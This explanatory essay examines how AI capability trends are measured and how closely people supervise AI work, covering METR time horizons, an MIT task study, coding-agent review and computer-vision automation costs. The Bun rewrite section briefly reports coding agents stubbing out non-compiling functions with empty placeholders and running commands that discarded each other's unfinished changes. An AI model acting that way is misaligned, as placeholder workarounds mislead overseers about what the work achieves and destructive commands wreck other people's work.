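The horizon has grown fairly steadily, even when people had reason to expect a leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025 because AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores. Progress did speed up, from a doubling about every 185 days in 2024 to one every 135 days, but without any very large jumps.

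The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Human timings are scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. In the January 2026 version, METR had them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best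 engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and bias the growth rate.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Time horizons may also grow smoothly while ability improves unevenly, or the reverse. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared that with how long the task takes a person. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent leap from GPT-4 to the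 models of early 2025 may come from horizons crossing this two-to-30-minute range.

METR's headline figures also cover the kind of work on which AI has improved fastest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can easily use reinforcement learning. METR's November update added tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

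### MIT's ratings by experienced workers

The MIT study covers a much wider range of work. Mertens and colleagues started from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and it selected 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then turned each task into short, realistic scenarios. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

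Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each scenario. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The researchers collected more than 60,000 ratings and also asked how long each scenario would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours.

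| Quality of answer, without edits | Share of answers, all models | Projected success rate in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60.0% | 88% to 97% |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85% to 96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | 78% to 91% |

At the minimally sufficient level, success rates ranged from about 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models improved from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

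Mertens and colleagues made the projections by extending this trend. They regard the projections as an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing at the same pace. But the projections could also be too low. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and METR's horizons have grown several times longer since then. The study cannot show whether progress on office tasks has sped up similarly.

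Even if the projections are right, people may still have to check most of the output in 2030, because a model that succeeds 94% of the time gives six bad answers in every hundred and somebody has to find them. Progress also slows as the success rate approaches 100%. At the study's measured rate of improvement, a model would need more than five years to go from 50% to 90%, and almost six more to reach 99%.

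The study's format leaves out much of what makes office work hard. Each scenario was about 150 words long and had to contain all the information needed to answer it, so models never had to search through files, open a spreadsheet or ask a colleague what the client wanted. Their answers could not exceed 700 words. Raters judged only the finished text and could miss an error in a convincing answer, much as doctors missed errors in their own dictated notes.

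Other tests of real work have had less favourable results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. These models were newer than any in the MIT study, but Epoch's standard was presumably higher than "minimally sufficient", and its tasks came from a working organisation instead of a 150-word description.

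In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison for software and research, between figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies and estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated estimates of the task length that a model completes 80% of the time were 33 and 41 times the companies' own figures for the same models. Naam's figures rely on converting another index into time horizons, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even a much smaller gap would make a 27-hour horizon on tidy tasks a poor guide to what a model can do unsupervised in an office.

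### Steep and flat curves

METR and MIT fit the same kind of formula to their results:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task duration)

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance gives odds of three. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A more capable model has a higher α, which raises the whole curve. The slope, β, is the change in log-odds when a task is ten times as long.

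Mertens and colleagues used METR's 2025 data to re-estimate the slope relating task length to a model's odds of success, and got −1.08. Their own MIT data gave −0.27. If a model has a 50% chance of completing one task, its chance on a task ten times as long is 25% with the METR slope (which multiplies the odds by 0.34) and 43% with the MIT slope (which multiplies them by 0.76).

| Task length, compared with a task the model completes half the time | Success with METR's slope | Success with MIT's slope |
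|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 90% | 63% |
| One tenth | 75% | 57% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 25% | 43% |
| One hundred times | 10% | 37% |

Crashing waves and rising tides differ in how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a steep curve, a model completes most short tasks, fails at most long ones, and is unreliable only in a band between them. As models improve, the band moves towards longer tasks, and people who do those tasks see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. With a flat curve, improvement raises success on short and long tasks at similar rates.

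Newer models in the MIT data improved about equally on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues compared frontier models from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024 and found slopes of −0.28 and −0.27, so the curve had risen with almost no change in steepness. Larger models, however, were better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

However, both the slope and the pace of improvement determine how sudden the change is. For success on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%, the log-odds have to rise by 4.4. With METR's slope, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.33, so the change takes about 13.5 doublings, or four years at 3.6 months each. In the MIT data, the log-odds for frontier models rose by 0.41 a year, and at that rate the same change would take almost 11 years.

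The four-year figure is rough because it combines a slope from 2025 with a growth rate from a newer set of tasks. It may also be too long. If Mertens and colleagues combined weak and strong models when they re-estimated METR's slope, their estimate would be flatter than the slope for any single model. A slope twice as steep would cut the period to two years. Even then, METR's data would show a fast change spread over several generations of models, and many workers would notice the change before it was complete.

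### Why flat curves give short doubling times

The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months in the MIT study, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest update. But success rates on MIT's tasks rose slowly. The doubling time was short mostly because success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer, so a small rise in success rates produced a large increase in the length of task models could complete at a given rate.

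Suppose two models each have a one-hour horizon, one on a steep curve with METR's slope and the other on a flat curve with MIT's. Each model's successor raises the chance of success on a one-hour task from 50% to 60%. On the steep curve, success then falls to 50% at 2.4 hours, which is the new horizon. On the flat curve, success falls more slowly with task length, so the new horizon is about 32 hours. The same improvement therefore doubles the horizon about once on the steep curve and about five times on the flat one.

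The same calculation reproduces MIT's figure. The slope for frontier models was −0.31, so doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.093. Models' log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year, enough to offset one doubling every 2.7 months. With a slope of −1.08, the same annual gain would give a doubling time of 9.5 months.

Time horizons also mean little in practice when the curve is this flat. Extending MIT's frontier curve until success drops to 50% gives a horizon of roughly 1,400 hours for the best models of summer 2025, or about eight months of full-time work. METR's estimate for GPT-5, from the same summer, was three and a half hours. The MIT study didn't test any eight-month tasks, and 99% of its scenarios took less than about five days. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

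By that measure, progress is faster on METR's tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the slope is −1.08, success on a fixed task rises from 50% to about 75% in a year. At MIT's rate, it rises to 60%.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the fourfold difference in slopes. One was that METR's set includes tasks that take a person only a few seconds. Models almost always complete these, which might make the whole curve look steeper. But when the researchers left out the shortest tasks, METR's slope flattened only from −1.08 to −0.99.

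Errors in estimated task durations could make MIT's curve look flatter than it is. If people misjudge how long tasks take, some short tasks get counted as long ones, and the measured difference between short and long tasks shrinks. The researchers simulated this by starting from METR's slope and adding random errors to the durations. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical guess was wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

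Mistaken ratings would have a similar effect, because they make good and bad answers look more alike. If raters were equally likely to accept a bad answer and reject a good one, they would have to be wrong about 37% of the time to flatten METR's slope to MIT's near the 50% point. That rate also seems too high to explain the whole gap. But smaller errors of both kinds would add up, so some of the gap could still be noise.

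The researchers also fitted a separate curve to each of the 41 models, to check whether MIT's curve was flat only because it combined them. With few exceptions, the separate curves were no steeper than the combined one.

The remaining difference is the kind of task. METR's tasks usually have a right answer, and a single mistake can ruin the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 10-step program 90% of the time, but a 100-step program only 37% of the time. One weak sentence rarely makes a memo or lesson plan unusable, even a long one. Mertens and colleagues think this difference may matter more than the others.

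Subject matter can't explain much of the difference. MIT's sample includes thousands of answers to tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, and the slope for those was −0.29, almost the same as for the whole sample. The format of the test is a more likely cause. METR's software tasks require a working result, which a program tests, while MIT's tasks require a text of up to 700 words, which a person reads. An answer about how to redesign a database can satisfy an experienced reader even if the redesign would have failed.

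The format may also make long tasks easier than they are in real life. A 150-word scenario leaves out most of the detail of a week's work, and the expected answer has to fit on about two pages. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt answers to long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper. But raters may have accepted a good outline of a task they knew would take a week, which would make the curve flatter.

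A model in the paper gives the slope a more precise interpretation. It assumes that a task contains a number of critical steps, which grows with the task's duration, and that an AI can get through only so many before it makes a fatal mistake. The slope is then

β = −γ ÷ σ

where γ measures how fast the critical steps multiply as tasks get longer, and σ measures how much success varies for reasons unrelated to length. Mertens and colleagues attribute differences in slope between kinds of work to γ. A flat curve would then mean that long tasks aren't much more fragile than short ones. But a large σ gives the same flat curve. In that case, some tasks are hard for AI and others easy, and a task's length reveals little about which is which.

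### Whether individual tasks change abruptly

The evidence suggests that σ is large. Duration explains very little of the variation in MIT's ratings. The regression has a pseudo-R² of about 0.005, where zero would mean that duration doesn't help predict success at all. Adding the model's size and release date raises it only to 0.014. Whether an answer was good enough depended mostly on other things, such as the details of the scenario, luck in that attempt or the strictness of the rater.

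Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, difficulty hardly rises with the time a task takes humans between two and 30 minutes, so a curve of success against duration would look almost as flat over that range as MIT's.

This weakens the inference from a flat curve to gradual automation. Suppose a hundred tasks each take a person two hours. In one case, AI's chance of completing each task rises by ten percentage points a year. In another, AI goes from always failing to always succeeding at ten of the tasks each year, and the rest don't change. The average success rate rises by ten points a year in both cases. If tasks of other lengths behave the same way, both cases produce a flat success-duration curve that rises at the same rate. But in the second case, a worker who does only one of these tasks could lose that work suddenly, and could not have predicted it from AI's low success rate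 on similar tasks.

The MIT study can't distinguish between these possibilities because each model answered a scenario only once. If one model fails and a newer one succeeds, the newer model may be much better at the task, or it may have succeeded by chance. In nearly all cases, only one person rated a scenario's answers, so it is also hard to tell whether the scenario was difficult or the rater was strict.

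If a model succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, it may have a 50% chance on each task, or it may always complete half of them and never complete the others. Researchers can distinguish these cases by having the model try each task twice. In the first case, it will succeed once and fail once on about half the tasks. In the second, both attempts at a task will always have the same result. Researchers can then give the same tasks to successive models to see how long each task remains one that models complete only some of the time.

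METR's two public data releases contain the necessary repeats. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), they contain about 42,000 and 24,000 runs, and in the second, 20 models have at least two runs each on most of the 228 tasks. The uncertain stage is common on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. It was inconsistent on the other ten, more than half of the 19. If tasks went straight from impossible to reliable, it would have been inconsistent on almost none.

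These results fit gradual progress better than jumps, at least for long software tasks. They don't show how long the uncertain stage lasts, which could be several years or just two or three releases. If models improve fast enough, a task may go from occasional to reliable success within a year. The average over many tasks would hide this because tasks reach that point at different times. The series of translation editing times also hid sudden improvements, because translators upgraded their software at different times.

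Repeated runs can also mislead. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* lists five possible sources of bias, including runs that are not independent and the removal of tasks based on their results. A faulty scoring program that rejects every correct solution, for example, makes a task look impossible. METR found some scoring errors when it revised its tasks, and removed or updated the affected tasks. If researchers instead dropped tasks that models always or never complete, models would look less consistent than they are.

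Nguyen and Fithian also had to allow for correlation between runs. Their statistical model gives each AI system one number for ability and each task one for difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of success. On its own, this makes the chance of success on every task follow the same smooth S-curve as AI improves, only at different dates. However, two attempts at a task by the same system tend to agree more often than these numbers predict, because a system may be unusually strong or weak on a particular task. A new system without that weakness could therefore bring a sudden gain on the task, even if its overall ability is barely higher.

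During the uncertain stage, workers have to check everything the AI does, as a clerk might check every invoice. An AI that completes a task six times in ten may save time, but someone has to find the four failures. Developers' experience of reviewing AI-written code gives some idea of how much work that takes.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in AI ability before METR introduced time horizons. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on adding and multiplying short numbers, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. If abilities appear this way, tests of today's models may not predict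 what the next ones can do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of these jumps to the scoring. The arithmetic test gave no credit for a nearly correct answer, so steady progress on each digit could look like a sudden leap, as with the ten-field invoices in the first section. When the researchers gave partial credit, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, both of which gave either full credit or none.

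Later work only partly supported them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tests, even with scoring that gave partial credit, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then improved. Scoring can exaggerate or create a jump, but some abilities do seem to appear only once a model predicts text well enough.

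METR and MIT both use all-or-nothing scores, so the same objection could apply to them. In the MIT data, at least, making the threshold stricter changes the shape of the curve little. The slope was −0.27 for minimally sufficient answers, −0.26 for answers as good as an average worker's and −0.21 for answers better than an average worker's.

Whether a test should give partial credit depends on how people use the output. An editor who corrects a draft has less to fix with every error the machine avoids, so a partial-credit score tracks the editor's work fairly well. A firm that wants to use the output unchecked needs the whole answer to be right. For that firm, a jump in the all-or-nothing score is useful even if the underlying ability improved smoothly, because it shows when checking may no longer be worthwhile.

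## Coding agents: how much review developers still do

Software developers adopted AI agents early, so they have more experience than most workers at checking what AI produces. Many have moved from approving each line the AI suggests to approving each action it takes, and then to reviewing finished work.

### From single lines to finished changes

The simplest coding assistants suggest the next few lines as a developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing and sharing code, offers an assistant called Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and led developers to accept and keep 20% more characters of suggested code. The second figure matters because a developer can accept a suggestion and then rewrite it.

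A *coding agent* can also open files, edit them and run commands. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, waits for the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval.

At the third stage, the developer hands over a whole task. Microsoft says Copilot's coding agent first became available in May 2025. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now starts work 50% faster* (2026), the agent works in its own cloud environment, where it changes the code and runs the project's tests. It then opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that somebody normally reviews before they are added to the program.

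Suppose a change needs 200 lines of new code. A developer who reviews suggestions of four lines each makes 50 decisions. One who approves each of an agent's actions might make 20, and one who reviews a finished pull request makes only one. But a careful reviewer still has to read all 200 lines, and may need longer to understand them than someone who watched the code being written. Supervision time falls only if the reviewer reads less of the code or something else checks it.

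### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from late 2025 and early 2026 for the second stage. It measures *turns*, which start when Claude Code begins working and end when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

Most turns are short. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, while the longest turns grew much longer.

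| Measure | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 | Under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| Use of full automatic approval | Users with under 50 sessions, then those with 750 | About 20% of sessions to over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Users with about 10 sessions, then more experienced ones | 5% to about 9% |
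| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | August to December 2025 | 5.4 to 3.3 |

A developer who starts 50 turns a day would see one of these very long turns about once a month, so the first row describes unusual use.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, including Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in the middle of this period. Anthropic argues that each new model would have brought a sharp jump if capability alone determined how long agents work. It suggests that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

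The published line is a seven-day average, which would turn a jump into a week-long ramp but couldn't spread it over three months. Differences between users could spread a jump over that long, if some developers gave a new model longer tasks on the first day and others waited weeks. Translated explained its smooth editing times in a similar way.

The mix of users also affects the figure. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. If the newcomers took as many turns as the existing users but never had long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, so the figure would fall even if nobody had changed how they worked.

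Anthropic thinks models could handle more independence than users give them. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours in METR's tests, while even the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. But Anthropic acknowledges that these numbers aren't directly comparable, since an agent may work much faster than a person, so the smooth trend across releases is better evidence for its view.

A later Anthropic study uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 to examine whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It reports that users now average 20 hours a week with Claude Code. How closely they watch the agent therefore affects about half of a normal working week.

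### Trust, habit and better software

Experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean the software has improved. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Manual approval is also the default, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never wanted.

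Experienced users also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting (32% of interruptions) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help.

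Interruptions reveal only the problems that users notice. A developer who has stopped paying attention will interrupt the agent less, just as a doctor who signs a note unread makes no corrections. To tell justified trust from habit, researchers could plant known mistakes in an agent's work and count how many its users catch.

People also supervise long tasks less closely than short ones. Anthropic found that, among agents other companies had built on its models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so supervision per action can fall even if the agents make mistakes just as often.

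The figures for Anthropic's own staff are better evidence that software improvements reduced supervision. Interventions per session fell by 39% in four months, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Claude itself classified the sessions as successful or not, and the staff were gaining experience at the same time.

### Two rewrites too large to read

In 2026 developers used agents to translate two very large programs into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a program for running and testing JavaScript code. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the translation of the software that runs Copilot's agents. The table also draws on *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex,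 2026).

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig (about 535,000 lines) | TypeScript |
| Size in Rust | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| How the code joined the main program | All at once | 128 pull requests |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

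One engineer led each project. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, reading either program would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Toub estimated that he spent roughly three weeks on his project. Even if he had spent all of that time reading, he would have had to read almost 7,000 lines an hour to finish. His teammates also reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*).

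Instead of reading the code, Bun's team relied mainly on a test suite with more than a million individual checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so the team could run them unchanged on the new version. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

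The compiler also did some of the checking. Many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, which the team had tried to catch through code review and testing. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. About 4% of the new code is in sections where some of those protections are turned off.

AI reviewers examined every change too. After one copy of Claude wrote some code, at least two others looked for reasons it might fail. They saw the change but not the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that the program would free the same memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible.

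Sumner mostly supervised this process and didn't correct the code by hand. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. He also compared much of the old and new code side by side. When the agents began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, he told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them. Before merging, he checked that the tests were actually running.

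GitHub's developers took smaller steps, replacing one component per pull request. They used automated tests and human review, and shipped 135 releases during the translation. Working this way meant they didn't have to trust the whole translation at once, and it made a fault in one component easier to trace.

Even Bun's million checks missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known *regressions*, things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards, all since fixed. In one, a line of Rust looked almost identical to the original Zig, but Rust treats such lines as checks for developers and leaves them out of the finished program. The line also did necessary work, so a feature failed for users but worked in the developers' version. Such mistakes are hard to spot because they look correct, like a plausible wrong word in a doctor's note.

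Releasing the program also took much longer than the 11 days spent writing it. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted that it still had no official release on July 27, 74 days after the merge. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (2026) reported the release in early September. Not all of that time went to checking the translation, since the team also fixed old bugs and made the program smaller.

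Both rewrites were unusually easy to check because the old program showed what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex notes that a new product has no old version to check against, and that even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Both companies also had a commercial interest in success, since Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot.

The rewrites also show how falling costs can suddenly change what firms do. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because the old program keeps gaining features while the team copies it, so a nine-month plan can take more than two years. Sumner says his team would not have attempted the rewrite without agents. Even if AI had been reducing the cost of rewriting gradually, a team could therefore go from rewriting nothing to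 rewriting a whole program once the cost fell far enough.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

Most development work has no million-check test suite, so people have more to review when agents write code faster. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from seven hours to two, and the team can finish 3.5 times as many changes. Review's share of the work rises from a seventh to half. If writing then took no time, the team could at most double its output again. But if each review takes two hours because nobody on the team wrote the code, the agent's original gain falls from 3.5 times to 2.3 times.

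Lockwood found signs of such a queue at Bun. Open pull requests from the project's automated account, which he used as a rough count of Claude Code's submissions, rose from 1,277 on July 9 to 2,475 on July 27. The agents were adding about 67 more a day than the team merged or closed. Some may have been duplicates or not worth merging, but a person or a program still has to sort them.

Teams can shorten the queue by having people review only some of the changes. In *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, Brekelmans (2026) reports that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on October 21. Reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would have given each engineer about three and a half minutes per pull request. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while the engineers focused on riskier ones and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. The team hadn't planned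 to work this way. Every few weeks the agents improved, part of the existing process stopped working, and the team changed it.

That day was probably exceptional. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that in an earlier project at the company, three engineers directing agents merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. All these teams work for companies that sell coding agents, and other firms may be slower to stop reading code. Paul Dix, who founded the company behind the database InfluxDB, believes line-by-line review is dying out, but 新智元 reports that he thinks traditional programming could last another ten years.

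More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI. They merge twice as many pull requests, and the share later reverted (undone) stays the same. The extra code may be no worse than the old, but the firm now has twice as many reversions. The developers may also have met the target by splitting their work into more pull requests. A firm can also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, so the share reverted leaves out some errors.

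The number of releases is closer to what users receive, and it can grow much more slowly. If the same firm's coding activity tripled while its releases rose by half, there would be twice as much activity per release. Some of that activity might have gone into larger releases, and some into code that was awaiting review or never used. Review may not be the only cause, because a team also has to decide what to build. But measuring how much code developers produce could greatly overstate the increase in software that reaches users.

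### Why rare errors keep people involved

Even a very reliable agent may need some supervision if its rare mistakes do serious damage. If an agent takes a harmful action once in every 100,000 actions, and a person needs three seconds to approve each one, preventing one harmful action takes about 83 hours of approvals, even if the person never misses one. That is far too much time if the usual harm is an hour of repairs, but not if the agent might delete the only copy of a customer's records.

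Developers can limit their review to actions they can't undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of other companies' agents appeared irreversible. Approving only those would take 40 minutes per 100,000 actions. Because this takes so little time, a firm might keep a person involved long after the agent had become reliable enough to do everything else alone.

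This works only if developers know in advance which actions could do harm. About two minutes into the main translation at Bun, copies of Claude that shared one set of files began running commands that set aside or discard unfinished changes, and disrupted each other's work. Sumner then banned those commands. For tests that could overload the computer, he had the operating system limit memory and processing power instead of relying on instructions. The computer still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Such mistakes do little harm in a translation that the team can resume, but on a live service customers could lose data, which is a firm reason to keep somebody watching.

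## Computer vision: when automating part of a task is cheapest

Rare but serious mistakes are one reason to keep people involved. Another is that making software accurate enough to work alone may cost more than paying people to do the part it can't. Economists have studied this closely for computer vision, software that interprets images such as X-rays of luggage or photographs of factory parts.

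### A factory that stops at 90%

Suppose a factory pays inspectors $1 million a year to look for defects in the parts it makes. It can buy software to do some of their work, and more accurate software saves more of their time. The table gives hypothetical annual costs.

| Share of inspectors' work automated | Inspectors | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $20,000 | $520,000 |
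| 80% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 95% | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,010,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |

Each extra percentage point of automation saves $10,000 in wages. Between 80% and 90%, each point adds $5,000 to the cost of the software, but between 90% and 95%, each point adds $20,000, so the factory stops at 90%. Software that could replace all the inspectors exists, but it costs more than employing them.

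### How the 2026 model works

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, turn this trade-off into a model and estimate it for jobs across the United States. In simplified notation, a firm compares two costs:

cost without AI = W

cost with AI = W − v × r × W + K

W is what the firm pays people to do the whole task, v is the share of their time spent on visual work, r is the share of that visual work the AI saves, and K is the cost of building and running the AI. A more accurate system has a higher r and K, and the firm chooses the accuracy that minimizes the total cost of labor and AI.

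To estimate r, Li and colleagues treat visual work as the removal of uncertainty:

r = (initial uncertainty − uncertainty after AI) ÷ (initial uncertainty − uncertainty after a worker), up to a maximum of 1

When n answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is the natural logarithm of n. Suppose an inspector sorts defects into eight equally common types and never makes a mistake. The uncertainty starts at ln 8, or 2.08, and has to fall to zero. Software that narrows each defect down to two types leaves ln 2, or 0.69, so it removes two thirds of the uncertainty. The model assumes that people's time falls in proportion. This assumption is based on experiments since the 1950s in which people took longer to choose when they faced more uncertainty.

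The model has three possible outcomes. The firm automates nothing if the wage savings never cover the cost of the system. It automates part of the task if extra accuracy starts to cost more than it saves before the software is as accurate as a typical worker. It automates all of the visual work if extra accuracy saves more than it costs up to that level.

Partial automation is common in the model because accuracy gets expensive quickly. Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 different settings and fitted this equation to the results:

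uncertainty after AI = c × (A ÷ data^p + B ÷ training steps^q + C ÷ model size^s + G)

The other letters are constants that depend on how many categories the software has to tell apart. For a task with two categories, q is 0.40, so halving the part of the uncertainty that comes from limited training takes 5.7 times as many training steps. A small system for such a task saved 80% of the visual work, and one with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation saved 91%. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the saving from 35% to 75%.

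### Estimates for the United States

The paper extends earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues asked which vision tasks would be worth automating if a firm had to choose between a person and a machine. They found that only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to tasks worth automating at the costs of the time.

Li and colleagues use the same list of 420 vision tasks but assume firms can automate part of a task. They asked 3,778 people who knew the occupations what workers' typical error rates are, and used GPT-4o to estimate how many categories each task involves. The table shows how much visual work would be worth automating, measured by what employers pay for it.

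| Who shares one AI system | Visual work worth automating |
|---|---|
| One firm | 10.8% |
| A narrow industry group | 96.7% |
| A broader industry | 98.3% |
| A whole sector | 99.1% |
| The whole economy | 99.6% |

The estimate for firms acting alone is less than half of Svanberg's. The option of automating only part of a task should, if anything, make more tasks worth automating, so the lower estimate probably comes from the new estimates of accuracy and cost. Even with a system shared across the whole economy, the work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of US labour compensation, because most work isn't visual.

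The gap between one firm and an industry comes from the cost of engineers. Li and colleagues assume that a system costs $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain, which comes to about $3.5 million over five years after discounting, or roughly $700,000 a year. If each worker costs $70,000 a year and spends a tenth of the time on the visual task, a firm needs 100 such workers to cover the engineering alone, even if the software does all their visual work. In the model, more than 99.99% of firms therefore automate nothing, and the 10.8% comes from a few very large employers.

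Those engineering costs come from a single IBM project, which built forecasting software rather than computer vision. They may also be out of date, since coding agents have made some projects, such as the Bun rewrite, far quicker. If agents cut engineering costs by 90%, 10 workers instead of 100 would be enough in the example above.

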